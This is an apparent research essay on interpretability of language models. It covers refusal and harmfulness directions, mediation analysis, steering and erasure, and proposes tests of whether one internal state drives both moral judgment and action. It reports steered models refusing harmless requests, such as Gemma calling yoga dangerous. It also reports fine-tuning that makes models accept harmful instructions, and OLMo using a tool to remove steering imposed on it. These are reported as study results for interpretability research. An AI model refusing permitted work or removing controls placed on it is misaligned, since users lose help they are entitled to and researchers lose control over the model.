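Research on refusal found something very similar. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction. They kept the vector that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least. When they added it to the models' activations, the models refused harmless requests too.

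When steered with the vector and asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused and explained that yoga can be dangerous. The vector seems to have changed both how the model assessed the request and what it did, as a state with two roles would. But a model that has begun to refuse will probably go on to give a reason, and the refusals in its training data usually cite harm. The explanation could therefore be a result of the refusal rather than its cause.

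The method couldn't separate harm from refusal. The contrasted texts differ in harmfulness, while the name "refusal direction" comes from what the vector does. Since the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones, sorting the texts by harm or by refusal would have given almost the same two groups. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the directions might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

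*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also computes the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but calls it a harmfulness direction. It uses scores along this direction to measure whether a model represents harm, and adds the vector to test whether refusal changes. This is a reasonable way to use a vector, but naming it a harmfulness direction doesn't establish whether it captures harmfulness or refusal.

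### Separating harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where the two don't match. They compared activations in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. At both positions, the model has already seen the full instruction.

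Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations at each position for harmful instructions that the model refused and, separately, for harmless ones that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmless instructions that the model refused and for harmful ones that it accepted. At the end of the instruction, these exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a harmless instruction that the model went on to refuse resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by behaviour, so the same instruction resembled other refused ones. The researchers also checked the neighbouring positions, but both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all the models only at the end of the instruction.

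They raise an objection to their own result. The activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness if the model refuses a harmless request because it mistakes it for a harmful one. Grouping the activations by the model's behaviour would then look the same as grouping them by its mistaken judgment.

Showing that a vector makes the models refuse doesn't answer the objection. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. The cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests. Someone who had found only one of these vectors and tested only its effect on refusal would have had no reason to suspect there was another.

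The reply inversion task distinguished the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by asking the model a question about the request. The prompt says, for example, that a user wants to make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model is told to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions therefore have the same effect on refusal but different effects on the model's stated judgment of harm.

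This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't just a second refusal direction, since a push toward refusing shouldn't make a model say "Certainly". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. "No" is the answer for a harmless request, but it is also a refusal word, and Zhao and colleagues describe the refusal direction as directly triggering such words. If that vector had made the model both treat the cake request as harmful and become more likely to say "No", the second effect could have hidden the first. Repeating the task with answers that don't sound like refusals, such as A and B, would remove this doubt.

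Two further results support the separation without relying on that task. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations that group by harmfulness. On one difficult class of harmful requests, it caught 75% in Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%. Further training that made models accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness reading, so a model can evidently still represent a request as harmful while accepting it.

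If the separation holds, the refusal case best fits the third explanation, in which a representing state produces a separate motivating state. Raising the harm representation changes the model's judgment and makes it refuse, while raising the refusal signal mainly makes it refuse. Similarly, raising the reading on a heating system's thermometer switches the heating off, but switching the heating off by hand doesn't change the reading.

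### Later studies of the split

Several groups have since found that harm and refusal lie along different directions. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the general structure recurs in five model families. The most detailed follow-up, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), supports the separation but finds it less clear-cut.

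Even the cosine depends heavily on the position each direction is taken from. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a harm direction taken at the end of the instruction separates harmful from harmless requests by five standard deviations, and its cosine with a refusal direction taken further along is 0.16. If the refusal direction is also taken at the end of the instruction, the cosine is 0.98, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to overlap in the examples used to compute the two vectors, another case of correlated components. Within the model's written reasoning, the cosine is 0.49. Since these figures all come from one model, there is no single angle between harm and refusal.

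Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the reply inversion task. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result then failed a stricter test, which used vectors of equal length and compared them with random ones. In that test, the harm direction reversed no replies and, if anything, pushed them toward "safe." The causal evidence for a separate harm direction is therefore weaker in Llama models than in Qwen.

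Reblitz-Richardson used interchange interventions on OLMo-3-7B, copying parts of the activation from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs that lead to opposite moral judgments. Copying 16 directions of moral content reproduced 66% of the effect of copying the whole activation on the model's moral judgment, but only 24% of the effect on its refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo seems to depend on harm and on things outside morality, while judgment seems to depend on a wider range of moral content. But with so few pairs, the uncertainty interval for the difference between refusal and judgment includes zero.

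In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so both functions seem to draw on the same content. This gives some support to the dual-role reading. But the content spans many directions, since the harm direction alone reproduced only 59% of the effect on refusal, and refusal and judgment could use different mixtures of those directions. The two functions also separate again before the output. At the point where the model settles its reply, the cosine between the directions for refusing and for disapproving is 0.08.

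But a low cosine doesn't establish that two mechanisms are separate. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that perpendicular directions aren't always independent under intervention, because changing one can alter the other's effect through later, nonlinear computation. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that refusal has no unique direction. In every model they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions, regions of activation space in which all the vectors control refusal. The angle between a harm direction and any one of these vectors is therefore a rather arbitrary measurement.

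Harmfulness and refusal also each split into several directions. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary with the kind of risk, and *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that they don't converge on a single direction as Olmo 3 7B trains. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates refusals of harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B from refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. It also cites earlier work that found a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. These directions were about equally effective at making models refuse, and differed mainly in the phrasing they produced.

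### How good it is and what kind of matter it is

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) found that two directions differ, though each could be taken for "the moral direction". The study used 227 pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In what the study calls a normative pair, the standard isn't a moral one. For example, someone either verifies a surprising statistic before citing it or simply trusts it. Descriptive pairs don't concern anyone's conduct. Each of the 14 models completed sentences such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is", and the study measured the model's evaluation as the total probability of words like "good" minus that of words like "bad".

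The researchers computed two directions from the activations at the last token. The stance direction is the average for acceptable versions minus the average for unacceptable ones. The category direction is the average for moral phrases minus the average for normative ones. The researchers fitted both directions on half of the pairs and added them to the activations on the other half, with random vectors of the same length for comparison.

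The effect of the stance direction can be expressed as a percentage of a pair's gap, which is the difference between the model's evaluations of the two versions. If a model gives the better version 0.2 and the worse one −0.2, the gap is 0.4, and an effect of 100% would raise the evaluations to 0.6 and 0.2. Adding the stance direction once, three quarters of the way through the layers, raised evaluations by 40 to 240% of the gap for all three kinds of pair in all 14 models. Stance directions computed separately from moral and normative pairs had cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 with each other, and those from descriptive pairs were nearly as close (0.62 to 0.88).

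The category direction, the vector for moral content mentioned earlier, by contrast makes models more likely to call a matter moral but lowers their evaluations of every kind of pair. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the drop was 5 to 51% of the gap. The cosine between the two directions lay between −0.01 and −0.47, so in some models the category direction points partly toward "bad". That probably explains why adding it makes models more negative.

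These directions would be easy to confuse. Immoral acts differ from neutral sentences both in subject matter and in being bad, so subtracting neutral sentences from descriptions of immoral acts would give a vector containing both directions. That vector would detect moral content and change moral verdicts, but most of its effect on verdicts would come from the stance component rather than from the model's recognition of a moral matter. Recognising the category may still contribute a little, since removing a related category direction weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models where Liga and colleagues tried it.

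The models seem to represent the moral category itself, not just topics that tend to be moral. Liga and colleagues compared driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. The scenario and the mistake are the same, but only the first endangers someone else. In 84% of 35 such comparisons, the typical model gave moral words a higher probability for the version that affects others.

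This split differs from the one between harm and refusal in a way that matters for besires, because a model can represent both what kind of matter something is and how good it is. Liga and colleagues measured the stance direction's effects through evaluative words, so their results don't show whether the same direction would also move a model to act.

### Do shared directions usually split?

If a direction has two functions, some intervention will almost certainly separate them, because two computations that each use several thousand learned weights will almost never use exactly parallel ones. If a dual-role state had to remain whole under every possible intervention, hardly any direction in a trained model could qualify, so learning that a particular one had failed would tell us very little.

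A fairer standard is how far the roles separate on inputs the model might actually receive. In the two-component example, the judgment and the choice fall on opposite sides on one prompt in ten when the correlation is 0.95. At a correlation of 0.999, they would do so on about 1.4% of prompts, nearly all of them close calls, and insisting on two states would seem pedantic. Refusal clearly doesn't count as one state by this standard, because models refuse some requests that they represent as harmless, and not all of these are borderline.

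We can't estimate how often directions split from the known cases, because nobody chose them at random. Refusal was a promising place to look, because people had already noticed assistants refusing harmless questions. Researchers have also tried and failed to split some directions. Liga and colleagues might have found one stance direction for morality and another for evidence or manners, but a single direction worked for all of them. This only shows different kinds of judgment sharing a direction, which is less than a besire requires.

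Refusal may also be unusually likely to split into separate directions because of how models learn it. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions for moral content had formed by the end of pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. Later training therefore seems to have added a mostly new behaviour to a model that already represented moral content. There would be less reason to expect separate directions for an assistant's task preferences if the same training taught the model both to value helpful tasks and to choose them. This is speculative, because a model could easily learn to tell worthwhile tasks from pointless ones during pretraining too.

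The refusal case does show that reading and steering can both succeed without one state having both roles. The preference vector has passed harder tests than the refusal direction had in 2024, but none in which what Gemma liked differed from what it chose. A prompt could create that difference by ordering Gemma to pick the task it rates lower. If the score at the task tokens then followed the rating, while the score at the end of the user's turn followed the choice, the preference vector would be tracking different things at different positions, just as the refusal direction did.

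## Which mediation tests could tell the explanations apart?

Ordering Gemma to pick the task it rates lower could separate its judgment from its choice, but it wouldn't show how one affects the other on ordinary prompts. Statisticians developed mediation analysis for such questions. Researchers change a cause while holding a later variable fixed to see how much of the effect passes through that variable.

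### Total, direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The drug can therefore affect the disease through the aspirin (the mediator) or independently of it.

Let Y(x, m) be the outcome when the treatment is x and the mediator is m, where x = 1 is the drug and x = 0 is no drug. Let M(x) be the amount of aspirin the patient takes under treatment x.

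- The total effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the difference the drug makes when patients take aspirin as they normally would.
- The natural direct effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). The patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The patient gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

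The natural direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. If aspirin does nothing on its own, the total effect of treatment is a full recovery, but both natural effects are zero.

*Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) uses another direct effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)), which holds the aspirin at its level under treatment. This total direct effect and the natural indirect effect always add up to the total effect. For Pearl's patient, the total direct effect attributes the whole recovery to the drug's direct route, even though the drug would have failed without aspirin. A difference between the two direct effects indicates that the routes interact.

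Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but an experimenter can run a language model on the same prompt repeatedly. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this repeatability to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

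### How the interventions work

The neuron experiment is an interchange intervention, with "man" in the source prompt and "nurse" in the target prompt. The resulting change in the output is the component's natural indirect effect. In a freezing experiment, the experimenter instead changes the prompt or an earlier component while holding a later component at its original value. Any change that remains in the output came through paths that bypass the frozen component.

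An ordinary interchange affects everything downstream of the component, whereas path patching isolates one connection. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops path patching into a general method, and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains that path patching builds on mediation analysis. Suppose component A at layer 20 might affect a choice through component B at layer 30. The experimenter runs the target prompt with A at its source value, holds everything between A and B at its target value, and records B's value. In a final run on the target prompt, A keeps its target value and B takes the recorded one. Any change in the choice comes from A's direct effect on B.

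Erasure replaces the activation h with h − (v·h)v, where v has length one, so that the score along v is zero. If behaviour changes, the model was using something along that direction. But zero may be an unusual score. If scores on ordinary text all lie between 8 and 12, erasing the direction moves every activation far outside that range.

In a double dissociation, one intervention affects the first of two functions but not the second, and another intervention does the reverse. In a 1995 study of brain damage, Antoine Bechara and colleagues found that damage to the amygdala impaired conditioned responses but not knowledge of the facts, while damage to the hippocampus did the opposite. Either finding alone would be weaker evidence, since one of the two abilities might be easier to disrupt. Similarly, a push that changes a model's choice but not its judgment may only show that the choice took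 a smaller push to change. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applied the same logic to transformers and found that damage to attention causes a different pattern of language errors from damage to feed-forward blocks. The patterns did not match those of human patients well enough to treat the components as counterparts of brain areas.

### Four toy models

Four toy models, one for each rival explanation, show what these interventions can distinguish. Each has a judgment J, an action Y and a state s that lies between −1 and 1 on ordinary prompts.

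1. One state: J = s and Y = s.
2. Two states: J = s₁ and Y = s₂, and the two almost always rise and fall together.
3. Chain: J = s, a later state m copies s, and Y = m.
4. Dormant route: J = s and Y = max(0, s − 3), so s has no effect on the action until it exceeds 3.

The dormant-route model leaves out whatever produces the action on ordinary prompts. If we added a separate term to Y that correlates with s, the score would also predict actions, and changing s would have the same effect as before.

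A probe for the judgment works in all four models. In the two-state model, if s₁ and s₂ are highly correlated, their average predicts J almost perfectly. A large injection also works in all four. Suppose every state starts at −0.5 and we add 6. The judgment rises to 5.5 in each model. The action rises to 5.5 in the first three and to 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 in the dormant-route model. Someone who ran only these two tests couldn't tell the models apart.

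The table gives J and then Y after each intervention. Every state has a value of 0.5 in the source prompt. In the models without a mediator, m stands for a later variable that affects neither J nor Y.

| Intervention | One state | Two states | Chain | Dormant route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| Add 6 along the vector | 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5, 2.5 |
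| Swap in the source's score | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Swap only the component that J reads | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Swap in the source's score and freeze m | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Swap only m | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 |

If the vector steers through a dormant route, swapping in a natural score changes the judgment but not the action. In the two-state model, swapping s₁ alone changes only one of these, and swapping s₂ alone changes only the other. In the chain model, freezing m stops the action from following s but doesn't affect the judgment.

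No intervention in the table gives a result that only the one-state model predicts. The evidence for that model is the failure of every attempt to separate the two roles, so it is only as good as those attempts. Erasure doesn't help, because setting the score to zero changes the action in all of the first three models. It leaves the action unchanged in the dormant-route model, but the natural swap already identifies that model.

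A real model may combine these patterns. Suppose that m = αs and Y = βs + γm. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) describes this linear model as the most widely used in the field. Raising s by 1 raises Y by β + αγ, where β is the direct effect and αγ is the effect through m. The one-state model has β = 1 and γ = 0, while the chain has β = 0 and α = γ = 1. If β were 0.3 and αγ were 0.7, freezing m would leave 30% of the effect. Estimating this share, with a margin of error, is therefore more useful than giving a yes-or-no answer.

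### A state that outlasts the steering

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran a well-controlled mediation experiment on valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Their vector is a mean difference between first-person passages about positive states, such as relief, and negative ones, such as dread. They removed the ten main directions in which neutral passages vary.

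In each conversation, the model visits two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7, six times each and writes a few sentences about every visit. Berg and Kaiser steer the model only during its visits to one of the zones. They then switch the steering off and ask the model to choose which zone to continue in. They measure the log odds that it chooses the steered zone.

Steering could influence this choice through the visible text, since a model steered toward dread writes gloomy descriptions and can read them later. It could also leave a trace in the KV cache, where attention blocks store a key and a value for every token. The key affects how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. Berg and Kaiser separated the two routes by feeding the finished text through the model again without steering, which rebuilds the cache. Any preference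 that remained came from the words. The difference in preference between the original and rebuilt caches was the effect of what steering had left in the cache.

Both routes mattered in OLMo-2-32B. In a stricter test, the model wrote everything without steering and was steered only while it reprocessed the passages about one zone. In one conversation, this raised the log odds of the steered zone from 1.78 to 3.53, although the visible text was the same.

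In mediation terms, steering is the treatment and the text is the mediator. The first experiment measures the hidden state's effect with the steered text in place, which is a total direct effect. The second uses unsteered text, so it measures a natural direct effect. Berg and Kaiser compared the two effects in matched runs and found that they differed detectably in only three models, by 11 to 16%, so the routes through the hidden state and the text interact fairly little.

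The hidden-state effect was robust in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Gilg and colleagues have their best steering results on Gemma. Asking which zone to avoid reversed the effect in every model that had shown one, so the vector doesn't simply make the steered zone's name more likely. Most models could repeat the passages word for word about as well with steering as without it, which suggests that steering didn't work by corrupting their memory of the text.

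The vector is unlikely to be using a dormant route that opens only under a strong push. Full strength was 30% of the activation's typical length in OLMo. At one thirty-second of full strength, which is under 1% of the typical length in OLMo, the effect was still detectable in all three models that Berg and Kaiser tested. This doesn't exclude an unnatural route that responds in proportion to any push, and no experiment swapped in valence scores from real passages.

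As a simple path-specific test, they also built mixed caches, with keys from the steered run and values from the unsteered one, and the reverse. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and values for most of it in Qwen3-14B, while both contributed in OLMo. The same steering result can evidently depend on different internal routes in different models.

These experiments separate the hidden state from the text, but not judgment from action. Berg and Kaiser didn't measure how the steered models rated the zones while holding their choices fixed, nor did they freeze a later state that might motivate those choices. The one-state, two-state and chain explanations all predict their main result.

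Their follow-up experiments are more informative about which kind of state it is. In the three models tested, when they rewrote the visits so that someone called Maya made them, steering those passages moved the model's own choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering its own visits did. Steering also moved the model's predictions about Sam, who had visited neither zone, at least as much as its own choice. The state seems to represent the zone as good or bad for anyone, which is a belief-like content. A Humean could add that the model already has a general disposition to choose good places. When Maya and the model both visited the zones in one conversation, the model gave its own visits somewhat more weight, but in OLMo random vectors produced a similar asymmetry.

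Berg and Kaiser also traced the effect through OLMo's training. It was nearly absent in the base model and became strong mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. The valence vector hardly changed, with a cosine above 0.995 between the base and final versions. The representation seems to have existed first and gained its influence on choice later. However, the base model also responded little to the visible descriptions. It had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it may not have been meaningfully choosing between the zones. Even if the state gained one of its roles during training, the two roles could still be inseparable afterwards.

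Picking a meaningless label is also a very limited kind of action. In Berg and Kaiser's final experiment, OLMo could use a tool to remove the steering imposed on it. It did so on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, against 4 to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random vectors. It did not reliably seek out positive steering. Escaping a bad state is closer to acting on a desire, but this experiment didn't separate the effect of the hidden state from that of the text, so the model may have been reacting to its own gloomy words.

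### Erasure that does damage, steering that doesn't help

A vector can change behaviour when added but have little effect when removed, or the reverse. Gemma made nearly all the same choices after Gilg and colleagues erased the preference vector that strongly steers it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* found the opposite pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to medical exam questions.

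The study looked at what it calls overthinking, in which the model answers a question correctly in at least 60% of its attempts but gets it wrong in a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. The study then tried 29 ways of steering the model with fixed vectors, but none reliably improved accuracy on the full test of 1,273 questions. In the three set-ups whose full answers the study examined, steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers, so weak steering alone doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

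Erasing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Erasing the overthinking direction fixed 131 wrong answers and made 177 right ones wrong. So the model uses something along that direction, but the result doesn't show that it uses a representation of overthinking. About 88% of the direction overlaps with a general difference between correct and incorrect reasoning, so erasing it could remove something the model needs to reason well. By the study's own account, its data can't distinguish this possibility from an error signal entangled with useful computation.

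The size of the damage also depends on the erasure method. The study labels its procedure LEACE, an established erasure technique, but according to a footnote, it only subtracts the component along the mean difference. A version that first adjusted for variation within each class caused a drop of 2.1 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

Steering could fail where erasure does harm if a state is necessary for a behaviour but not enough to produce it. As a toy model, suppose that s lies between 1 and 3 on ordinary questions, and that an answer is correct only when s is in this range and several other conditions hold. Erasure sets s to 0, which makes correct answers wrong, but no value of s can fix an answer that is wrong for another reason.

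### Why removal can mislead

When researchers remove a component, other components often seem to compensate, which makes the removed component look less important than it was. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the other components were already counteracting the removed one, and that most of the compensation comes from taking away what they counteracted rather than from a response to damage.

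For example, suppose the action is Y = 2s + c, and a later component computes c = −s. When s = 1, c is −1 and Y is 1. Erasing s (setting it to 0) also sets c to 0, so Y falls by only 1. If we freeze c at −1 before erasing s, Y falls by 2, from 1 to −1. The direct effect of s is 2, and its effect through c is −1.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually changed these neurons' activations from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite, and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 components the neurons could reach, 68 responded, roughly linearly; 52 counteracted the neurons' effect and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths reasonably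 well, but the linear pattern did not hold beyond the natural range.

They also point out that setting a neuron to zero doesn't control how much the signal changes. Depending on the prompt, it might weaken, cancel or reverse the signal. Swapping in the value from a matched prompt avoids this, since the experimenter knows what the new value normally means.

Counterweights may partly explain why erasing the preference vector had so little effect on Gemma. But if they cancelled the vector's influence within the natural range, they should also have weakened steering there. The explanation would work best if Gilg and colleagues steered strongly enough to leave that range. Repeating both experiments at natural strengths would test this.

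### When two causes interact

A state's effect may also depend on another state that the source prompt changes. In the earlier example, Y = g × s, and an instruction to pick the worse option changes g from 1 to −1. Suppose the target prompt has s = −0.5 and g = 1, and the source has s = 0.5 and g = −1. Y is −0.5 on both, so the total effect of changing the prompt is zero. Yet putting only the source's value of s into the target raises Y by 1, and so does putting in only its value of g.

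*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that natural direct and indirect effects are certain to add up to the total effect only in linear models, though they may come close in practice. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that in GPT-2, which is far from linear, the total effect of gender was roughly the sum of its direct and indirect effects. The summed effects of changing attention heads one at a time differed from the effect of changing them all together by at most 11.3%. However, gender bias is a simpler case than preference, and a model following instructions is likely to have many states like g. Experimenters can check whether the effects add up by measuring the direct effect twice, first with the mediator held at its target value and then at its source value.

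### Searches that can fit anything

The toy models also assume that we know where s₁, s₂ and m are. In a real network, researchers have to search for them, and if the search method is too flexible, it will produce apparent matches even when the variables don't exist.

Distributed alignment search uses a linear map to try to match the variables of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that gives the right outputs can then be matched to any network that also gives them, and interchange interventions would confirm the algorithm perfectly.

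The main reason is that different inputs nearly always produce different activations. A complicated enough map can therefore identify the exact input from its activation, compute the algorithm's output, and substitute an activation that produces that output. Researchers can then mistake the map's computation for the network's.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. When the task was to work out which person, such as Mary or John, receives an object, flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training. But flexible maps stayed near 50% for one algorithm on a different task. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it will work on new inputs.

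A flexible search could seem to confirm the one-state model in a network that has two states, or the chain model in a network that has one. Restricting the search to linear directions helps, but it assumes that models store information linearly. It therefore makes sense to fix the direction before running the interventions, test it on new scenarios, and repeat the search in a network with random weights.

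The level of detail can also decide the result. The chain model looks exactly like the one-state model if m is left out. Freezing a whole later layer makes even the one-state model look like a chain, because it blocks every effect of s on the action.

Researchers can make the choice of m less arbitrary by checking whether freezing it affects the judgment. If m merely passes s along, freezing it should stop both the judgment and the action from following s. In the chain model, freezing m affects only the action. Researchers have to measure the judgment from the model's answer, because a probe placed before m would follow s in either case.

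### A test sequence for moral valence

A vector that represents how right or wrong an action is would be a good subject for these tests, because besire theorists usually have moral judgments in mind. The stance direction in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* is a promising candidate, since removal experiments showed that the models need it for their judgments. Nobody has yet shown whether it changes what the models do.

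1. Fix the measurements first. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) supplies a suitable pair. It asks a model to judge an action as an observer, then puts it in the same scenario as the agent and logs what it does. Use neutral answer options, such as A and B, and rotate them. Results of this sort depend on how researchers choose the source prompts and what output they read, as *Weight Patching* (2026) notes, so these choices should also come before the interventions. Include scenarios where the model judges an action wrong but takes it anyway.

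2. Swap natural scores. Pair scenarios that differ in one morally relevant detail, such as whether a lie protects someone or cheats them. Replace the valence score in one with its value in the other, and measure both the judgment and the action. Compare the changes with those from random directions and from changing the prompt itself. The clamping test can then check whether the effect relies on unusual neuron activity.

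3. Try to split the vector. Fit one direction to the judgment and another to the action, using scenarios where the two disagree. On new scenarios, swap each direction separately and look for a double dissociation.

4. Look for a separate motivating state. A good candidate for m would respond to a direct order as well as to moral valence. Swap the valence score while freezing m, and then swap m alone. Measure the judgment and the action each time, and use path patching to check that valence reaches the action through m.

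5. Change the goal. Tell the model to take whichever action it judges worse and repeat the natural swaps. If a higher valence score now makes an action less likely, the instruction is setting the direction of the push, as the dial does on a thermostat.

Some of the decisive results are null results, and a small experiment can miss a real effect. The medical study handled this well for one of its steering methods by setting a threshold of 2.5 points in advance, below which a change would count as no effect, and then testing whether the data ruled out a larger change. A moral-valence study would need a similar threshold for each row of the table below.

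| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| One dual-role state | Swapping one component changes the judgment but not the action and another does the reverse, or the push toward an action reverses when the goal changes |
| Two states that occur together | No component changes the judgment or the action alone, even in scenarios where the two disagree |
| A representing state that produces a separate motivating state | Valence still affects the action just as much when every plausible candidate for m is frozen |
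| A readable state with no natural part in the behaviour | Swapping in natural valence scores changes the action by a substantial share of what changing the prompt does, without unusual activity in later layers |
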